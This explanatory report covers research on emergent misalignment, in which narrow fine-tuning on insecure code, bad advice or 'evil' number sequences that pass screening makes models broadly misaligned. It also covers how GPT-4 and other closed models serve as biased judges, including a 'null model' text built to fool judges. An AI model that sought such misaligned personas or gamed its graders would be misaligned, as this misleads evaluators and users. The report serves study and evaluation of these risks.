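GPT-4o also served as the judge. It rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers discarded answers scoring below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers scoring below 30 for alignment as misaligned. The paper's supplement explains that each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gave a 60% probability to "20" and 40% to "40", the score would be 28. This method requires token probabilities, so GPT-6 Astra could not replace GPT-4o as the judge.

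The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, but very low for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. The first was trained on secure code, and the second on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became similarly misaligned. The third control shows that flawed code alone does not produce the effect. They suggest that the model picks up on the apparent intention behind the answers, which is malicious only when the user has not asked for a flaw.

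### Looking inside the model

The API let the researchers show that the fine-tuning data had changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but not what had changed inside the model. For some research questions they used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They tested it every ten steps during training and found that stopping early would not be a simple way to prevent misalignment. They also trained its base version, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and it also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. This result is less clear because the base model answered everything in code, and some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

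OpenAI's own researchers could open GPT-4o itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer. By running the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, they found the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations:

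h' = h + α·w

where h is the list of activations, w is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The top one, which the team called the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious personas because they make such answers more likely, and that this also brings out the personas' other behaviour.

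They also collected evidence that was unavailable to API customers. When they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with rewards for bad answers, its raw reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the behavioural test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

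Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case for an audit. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short training run. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat their analysis of GPT-4o, because it requires the model's weights.

Academics can repeat the same kind of analysis on open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. Using publicly available sparse autoencoders, the team found that features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation had become more active. Steering one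 feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time.

Results from these models only partly supported the persona explanation. Only about a fifth of the features the team selected as promising caused misalignment, though randomly chosen features almost never did. In two of the four models, suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably remove misalignment from the fine-tuned versions. A feature can therefore cause misalignment without being the one that training strengthened.

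Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, so the format or the machine-written style seems to matter. The team had to use a public collection of documents because the developers of the four models have not disclosed their training data.

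Other groups reproduced the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and reached a rate of 40% with 14 billion. Many university groups can run such experiments. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a typical training run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end graphics chip.

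The three kinds of access also helped with a dispute about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect as the erosion of a model's safety training. If that were the whole explanation, the control models that learned to comply with harmful requests should have become broadly hostile too, and fine-tuning should have had little effect on a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues used an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Outsiders could not have run this test on GPT-4o, and the nearest substitute available to Betley and colleagues was the Qwen base model.

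Betley and colleagues had the least access of the three teams, but they could make the claim that matters most to the public, that a widely used commercial model behaves this way. Wang and colleagues could identify which features control the behaviour in that model, but readers have to trust OpenAI's account. Anyone can check Vetter and colleagues' findings, though their largest model has 27 billion parameters and the features that matter differ from model to model.

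### What a fine-tuning API hides

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describe what customers can control when they train OpenAI's models. Customers control much less than a researcher does with open weights.

| Part of the experiment | Through the API | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer supplies it; provider may reject it | Researcher's choice |
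| Number of passes through the data, batch size | Customer's choice | Researcher's choice |
| Learning rate (the size of each adjustment) | Customer sets a multiplier of a rate the provider chose | Researcher's choice |
| Which weights the training changes, and how | Provider's choice | Researcher's choice |
| Intermediate versions | One after each pass, last three kept | Any step |
| Starting point | The models the provider offers | Often the base model as well |

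The missing information only slightly weakens the main finding. The models trained on secure and insecure code went through the same service, so if OpenAI treated both jobs alike, the data must have caused the difference. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Betley and colleagues infer from GPT-4.1's higher rate of misaligned answers that the effect grows with a model's ability, but OpenAI's service may also have trained GPT-4.1 differently.

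The training method can matter a great deal. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + s·B·A

where s is a scaling factor, B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights, training at rank 1 adjusts 8,192 numbers and training at rank 64 adjusts 524,288. Microsoft does not list the rank among the settings that customers can choose.

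*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the rate of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64. This may be partly because the model increasingly answered in code, but even among coherent prose answers the rate fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. An API customer who found no emergent misalignment could not tell whether the model resisted it or the provider had used a high rank. The same study found hardly any effect in a 14-billion-parameter model, although Turner and colleagues had reached 40% at that size with different data. The size at which the effect appears therefore seems to depend on the data and the training method.

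Providers also screen fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft scans the training data and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content, then tests the finished model for harmful responses before customers can use it. OpenAI screens both the data and the model. This could bias a study of misalignment, because the provider might withhold the most misaligned models.

Customers may not know why a fine-tuning job failed. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that OpenAI had rejected a data file as unsafe for its newer models, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its public moderation tool had flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another user reported that a model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed OpenAI's safety tests once and later failed them. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent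 this. These are individual complaints, but they suggest that a researcher who repeats an experiment may face different rules.

Screening can also miss data that causes misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 examples contained only numbers, though ones like 666 and 911 appeared more often than usual. GPT-4o still became misaligned after training on them, most clearly when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. A filter for harmful content would flag little in such a file, but might reject the openly harmful examples that a researcher needs for a control group.

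### Who can still fine-tune a closed model

The main argument for restricting fine-tuning is that it can weaken a model's safety training. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and gave no reason in its notice. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and in July it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A research group that had trained models for one paper and then stopped using them would have lost access in July. The remaining customers will lose the service in January 2027, when OpenAI will also retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with their fine-tuned versions, including any that Betley and colleagues still have there. GPT-4o mini, which Vetter and colleagues used as their judge, will be retired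 at the same time.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning service, in which customers supply a grader instead of example answers, was even more limited. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini as supported, a model OpenAI scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026.

Microsoft still offered supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2026, but offered reinforcement learning on GPT-5 only in a private preview. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not provide fine-tuning through its own API, and referred customers to a preview on Amazon's Bedrock service. The announcement Anthropic linked to dates from 2024 and concerns Claude 3 Haiku, a small model now several generations old. Tessl, a software company, wrote after OpenAI's decision that businesses could still fine-tune Claude through Bedrock and Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI service.

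Academics therefore cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's own APIs to test whether emergent misalignment is stronger in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 than in GPT-4.1. They may be able to study a related effect by putting the bad examples in the prompt, which requires only black-box access. This did not work in the original study, according to a referee's summary in the Nature paper's peer-review file, but Vetter and colleagues cite later work by Afonin and colleagues in which it did. A positive result would show that the model can pick up broad bad behaviour from narrow examples, but not that training on those examples would make the change permanent.

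## GPT-4 as the judge of chatbot answers

In the emergent misalignment study, GPT-4o both produced answers and graded them. Grading with a closed model was routine by then. Academics had begun using GPT-4 as a judge model (a language model that grades the outputs of other models) in 2023, because existing tests did not suit chatbots. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but it can't assess whether a blog post about a trip to Hawaii is engaging. Counting the words the post shares with a reference answer doesn't help much either, since many different posts would be good.

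People can judge such answers, but this is slow and expensive. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat these votes as the best available human standard but say they are too expensive to collect for guiding model development. GPT-4 could quickly grade hundreds of answers through an API. It was also the strongest model academics could pay to use, and OpenAI had trained it on human feedback, so researchers had reason to hope its preferences would resemble people's.

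### The procedure and its first test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ways to use a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, with instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain its view briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score from 1 to 10. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models, because comparing 20 models with one another takes 190 pairings. But it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes.

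"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

| Votes counted | Expected by chance | GPT-4 and a person agree | Two people agree |
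|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, first question | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| All votes, follow-up | 33% | 66% | 67% |
| Ties left out, first question | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| Ties left out, follow-up | 50% | 85% | 82% |

GPT-4's reputation as a judge rests on its agreement with people in more than 80% of comparisons, a figure that excludes ties. On the first question, that leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The excluded ones, more than a third of the total, are the close cases, and including them lowers agreement to 66%. People don't agree with one another much more often, so GPT-4 was a fair substitute for a single graduate student as judge. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was far better than the other, but about 70% when the two were close, which is when researchers usually need a judge.

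Zheng and colleagues also looked for systematic errors:

- *Position.* They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked the judge to compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer 75% of the time.
- *Length.* They padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.7%.
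- *Own style.* GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own 25% more. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They considered the data too limited to settle whether the bias was real.
- *Wrong answers.* GPT-4 accepted an incorrect solution to a maths problem in 14 of 20 trials. In one case it graded a total of $295 as correct, although it had worked out the right total, $280, when asked the question by itself. When the judge first solved the problem alone and then saw its own solution next to the two answers, the errors fell to 3 in 20.

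A later test set, *JudgeBench* (2024), consists of pairs of answers that are hard to judge. A GPT-4o judge was right on 56.57% of them, only slightly better than chance.

### What position bias does to a win rate

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 questions and sees each pair of answers in both orders. On 30 questions it always picks the answer it sees first, so its verdict reverses when the order does. Of the 70 stable verdicts, A wins 42 and B wins 28. A 30% reversal rate is realistic. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 reversed 25% of its verdicts on news summaries, GPT-3.5 58% and a small Llama 2 model 89%.

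| How the researchers count | Win rate reported for A |
|---|---|
| One order only, A always first | 72% |
| One order only, A always second | 42% |
| Both orders, a reversal gives each model half a win | 57% |
| Both orders, reversals left out | 60% |
| Both orders, A must win twice | 42% |

All five figures describe the same two sets of answers. A paper that reports "A wins 42%" without giving the 28% for B and the 30% for ties makes A look worse than B, even though A is better. When the models are closer in quality, the order in which their answers are shown can decide the winner. If the stable verdicts were 36% for A and 34% for B, A would win 66% of the comparisons when shown first and 36% when shown second.

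Researchers can halve the cost by showing each pair once in a random order. The expected result is then 57%, but the random order alone can shift the actual result by about five points either way. They can also add worked examples to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency on MT-Bench from 65% to 77.5%, but it quadrupled the cost and didn't necessarily make the judgments more accurate.

Counting reversals as ties creates its own problems. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had one open-weight Llama model score answers individually and compare them in pairs. Its scores conflicted with its pairwise verdicts for 23.32% of pairs. Its verdicts also contradicted one another in 15.22% of groups of answers. For example, A might tie with B and B with C, while A beat C. Most contradictions involved ties. The researchers reduced the two rates to 14.89% and 4.40% by using the probabilities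 the judge assigned to every possible score or verdict, instead of only the one it output. This method requires token probabilities, as does the grading in the emergent misalignment study.

### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that began at Stanford, gives each model a single score, called its win rate. The model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own answer to the same instruction. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer.

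AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not at first correct for length, because people also prefer longer answers. Developers could therefore raise a model's score by making its answers longer. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition, but Dubois and colleagues raised its score to 64.3% by asking it for as much detail as possible and lowered it to 22.9% by asking it to be concise.

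They then estimated what each model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic( a + b·tanh(ΔL / s) + c·g )

Here a is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and g is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients b and c measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the model's chance of winning. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and tanh flattens out, so an extremely long answer gains little over a very long one. To remove the effect of length, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the average. If quality and difficulty together contribute −0.5 and length contributes 0.8, the model has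 a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance is 38%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompt changes. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Several open-weight models fell, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them to the leaderboard. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction also treats extra length as worthless, which is wrong when the user needs the detail.

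Correcting a judge for one known bias doesn't protect it against someone who looks for new ones. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gave the same uninformative text in reply to every question. Simple pleas such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons, but a text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified model had 57.5%. The length correction raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points because its text was short. The null model also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best genuine result was 8.96.

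The team needed only API access to the judge and designed the text without using the benchmarks' own questions. The result shows that a judge can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still fail completely on answers written to fool it. It doesn't invalidate the scores of ordinary models. Anyone who read the answers would have spotted the trick at once, but a less obvious version might go unnoticed on a leaderboard where nobody reads them.

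### Judges that favour their own text

MT-Bench left open whether judges prefer their own answers. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with summaries that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people had written of 2,000 news articles. They could detect bias between two models without human ratings. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, an unbiased GPT-3.5 that judged quality in the same way would prefer its own 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, which meant that at least one of the judges was favouring itself.

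The researchers suspected that the models recognise their own writing. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. To test whether recognition was linked to preference, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognising their own text, and the models' preference for it rose and fell roughly in proportion. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers concede that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When they labelled the summaries with the wrong authors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the text labelled as their own, but on only one of the two sets of articles. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work traced the preference partly to how familiar a text is to the judge, regardless of who wrote it.

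Self-preference often leaves a ranking unchanged. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same order, though their scores differed. Mistral Large gave itself a 45.5% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. Part of this gap was general leniency, since Mistral Large also scored Claude and the older GPT models higher than the other judges did.

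### Judges that favour their students

Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem if the model under test learned from the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge may favour such a model. Developers often train models on a stronger model's text because this is cheaper than paying people to write it.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the students against one another. For two judges i and j, the leakage score is

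PLS = ½ · [ (W_ii − M_i) / M_i + (W_jj − M_j) / M_j ]

where W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and M_i is the average of the win rates that i and j give that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The scores for Llama and Gemini were 16.4% and 21.9%, and those for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama could still share a preference, which the score would miss because it measures how far two judges differ.

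The closer the relation between the judge and the source of the training data, the larger the effect:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model of the same series | 8.9% |
| A newer series from the same company | 2.8% |

The last figure may understate the problem, because the judges used were older and weaker, and inconsistent verdicts would dilute any bias. Leakage also rose with the share of training data generated by the judge, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

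The judges could not tell which answers came from their students, so recognition of the kind GPT-4 showed with summaries can't be the whole explanation. A small classifier could identify the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried some signature, much of it stylistic. When a third model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The researchers had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for this test because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5.

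The evidence from a real leaderboard is weaker. AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT output an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena did. Three models are too few to separate leakage from other causes, such as answer length.

To rule out leakage, a researcher would need to know whether any model she compares was trained on outputs from the judge or a closely related model. She would also need to know whether the judge was trained on outputs from the models she compares, which can also cause bias. Most developers keep their training data secret, and a developer whose contract forbids training on a rival's outputs has an extra reason to do so. If familiar text is enough to trigger self-preference, she needs to know the judge's training data to avoid that as well. Otherwise, self-preference seems easier to avoid than leakage, because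 she knows which model is the judge.

A researcher without the data can compare judges from several companies and rewrite all the answers in one style. Li and colleagues found that telling the judge about the bias did not help. Their most effective remedy was to measure and correct the bias using a separate set of examples, which reduced the gap between errors for and against GPT-4's student models from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

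### Current advice and open-weight judges

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026) presents a checklist of 45 questions for researchers who use judge models. Under the checklist, researchers should report the judge's exact version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the full prompt and how the final score was computed. They should also state whether the model is proprietary and, if so, whether they offer an open alternative. Before the main study, they should run a pilot that includes difficult cases and tests both validity (whether the scores measure what they are meant to) and reliability.

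The most useful part of this advice is to validate the judge again for each new task. Many papers cite the agreement on MT-Bench as if it applied everywhere, although it was measured on general chat questions and models from 2023. But the checklist can't make a closed judge reproducible. The sample verdicts in the MT-Bench paper came from the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

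*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company EPAM, recommends choosing a judge from a different family than the models under test. The paper acknowledges that one of its experiments breaks this rule. In another experiment, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of varied models. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 judges on records of models operating a computer and found that judges from different model families agreed almost as much as judges from the same family (0.709 versus 0.731, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement) and struggled with the same cases. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a vote of eight untrained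 judges predicted human choices less well than Qwen3-8B, a single open-weight model trained on human preferences.

GPT-4 has largely lost its original advantage as a judge. *OSReward* places the best open-weight judges just behind the best closed ones, though small open-weight judges lag. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compared six judges with human experts on translations from English into formal logic. Agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, and the newest proprietary models did worst. This is one specialised task, but it shows that the strongest model isn't always the best judge.

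Prometheus, an open-weight model trained for grading, performs about as well as GPT-4 when given a detailed rubric and a reference answer, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites work in which specially trained judges did well in particular settings but could not replace GPT-4 in general. It also warns that a judge running on a researcher's own computer may give very stable scores that people would disagree with.

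With open weights, researchers can correct a judge's biases inside the model, which no text-only API permits. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) locates the directions in a judge's activations that carry its position and length bias and switches them off. With GPT-4, academics could only swap the order of the answers, correct the scores afterwards and compare the results with human votes.

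## Closed models as judges of harmful output

Safety researchers also rely on closed judges, but usually to assess a single answer instead of choosing between two. The judge decides whether the answer is harmful enough to count as a failure of the model under test. Researchers summarise the verdicts as an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that a grader counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, 66 of which reported such a rate.

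### Building an attack success rate

Suppose a team sends N harmful requests to a model. A judge scores each answer under a written grading instruction, and the team counts every score at or above a cutoff c as a success:

attack success rate = (number of answers with a score of at least c) / N

A research team has to choose the requests, how to collect answers, the grading instruction, the judge and the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful. Each choice can change the measured rate of harmful answers, even when the tested model stays the same.

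*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the software wrapped around the model, the study's main subject, explained 0.5%. These benchmarks cover traits such as bias and flattery, but test sets of harmful requests also differ in difficulty.

In the same study, using multiple-choice instead of open questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Part of that gap comes from the grading, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Results also depend on how many answers researchers collect per request, because they normally count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of them, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent,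 a team that collects 50 answers per request will report success on 64% of requests even when every answer is harmless.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a test with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Changing the judge's grading instruction moved the share of answers judged harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points. Even rewording the instruction without changing its meaning moved the share by up to 20.1 points. Nobody had labelled the disputed answers by hand, so the test can't show which wording was right.

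Many teams do not write their own definition of harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the evaluator, and only five developed their own.

### Eight evaluators, one set of answers

Wan and colleagues kept the answers fixed to isolate the effect of the judge and the cutoff. They ran the same automated attack on two older open-weight models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 harmful requests each. One of them then labelled all 1,040 answers. For dangerous subjects such as weapons or hacking, she counted an answer as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even steps that might not work. For less dangerous subjects such as fake news, she counted an answer only if it could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes.

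The eight evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four grading instructions for GPT-4o. The classifiers included Llama Guard 3, Meta's open-weight safety classifier, and an open-weight classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark designed to replace the incompatible set-ups of earlier papers.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | False alarms | Kappa |
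|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | .65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | .76 |
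| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | .71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | .81 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders assigned verdicts at random, each at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with the human labels on 960 of 1,040 answers, or 92.3%, which is lower than the 95.4% that a program labeling every answer harmless would have reached. The tool flagged 5.6% of the answers and the annotator 4.6%, so chance alone would give 90.3% agreement, and kappa is only (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about .21.

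A judge's overall rate can also be correct when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. The GPT-4o judge with a scale and no criteria produced an overall rate of 4.6%, exactly the human figure, but it missed a third of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged the same number of harmless ones.

These errors affected the comparison between the models. The human labels show little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. OpenAI's tool made Llama 3 look clearly worse, mostly because it receives only the answer and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look better because it missed 14 of that model's answers to misinformation requests. This gap was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

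With the GPT-4o judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the harmful rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only the top score counted, as in some papers. The stricter cutoff also lowered kappa to .31. The choice of cutoff made little difference for a judge with a scale from 0 to 10, because nearly all of its scores were at one end or the other.

Large differences appeared regardless of which evaluator was used. After the team disabled the two models' ability to refuse, the rates from the eight evaluators ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%, all far above the first set. An evaluator is therefore good enough to show that a safeguard has stopped working, but much less reliable for ranking two models a few points apart. The human labels come from one person applying one written criterion, and another annotator might have applied it differently.

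### When one judge replaces another

Grades also change when a team moves to a newer version of the same judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured this with judges that scored machine learning research proposals. The effects may differ in size for harmful text, but the kinds of change the paper distinguishes apply to any judge that gives scores.

The researchers collected 348 proposals whose weaknesses human reviewers had already identified, and had an old and a new version of each judge score them under the same prompt. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, a fixed reference set with 12 sound and 12 flawed examples. The researchers first used three pairs of open-weight judges, so the old versions could not change or disappear, and later added two pairs available through APIs. They registered their methods before each stage of data collection and gathered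 14,882 judgments in all.

| Old and new judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Turnover in the top 30% of proposals | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (compatible with zero) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The results show that newer judges are not always harsher. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, but a larger DeepSeek model was 0.42 more lenient than a smaller one. Part of the turnover in the table is noise, since rerunning the same version also changes the selection. The new version added 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

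Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and the number of defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so only the step from assessment to score had failed. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version of the model graded computer code without this problem.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether a difference in subject knowledge explained the gap between the versions. They gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, and the gap barely narrowed. Irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect. Giving both versions a list of the proposal's defects seemed to help with Qwen, but the effect did not appear in a registered replication with Mistral.

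They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g( w·z(x) + b )

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each quality, b is its general leniency, and g converts the total into a point on the scale. If only b changes, every proposal moves in the same direction and a formula can convert old scores into new ones. If g becomes flat, as with Mistral, the new scores contain too little information to convert.

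Conversion also fails if w changes. Suppose the old judge gave two proposals a 6, and the new one gives the first a 4 and the second an 8. No formula based only on the old score can produce both new scores. Something similar happened with Gemma, whose new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. These shifts nearly cancelled out in the average. For both Gemma and Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

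Their rule for switching judges takes about 200 calls on the anchors, with the checks in this order:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good from bad? | Over half its scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the ranking changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
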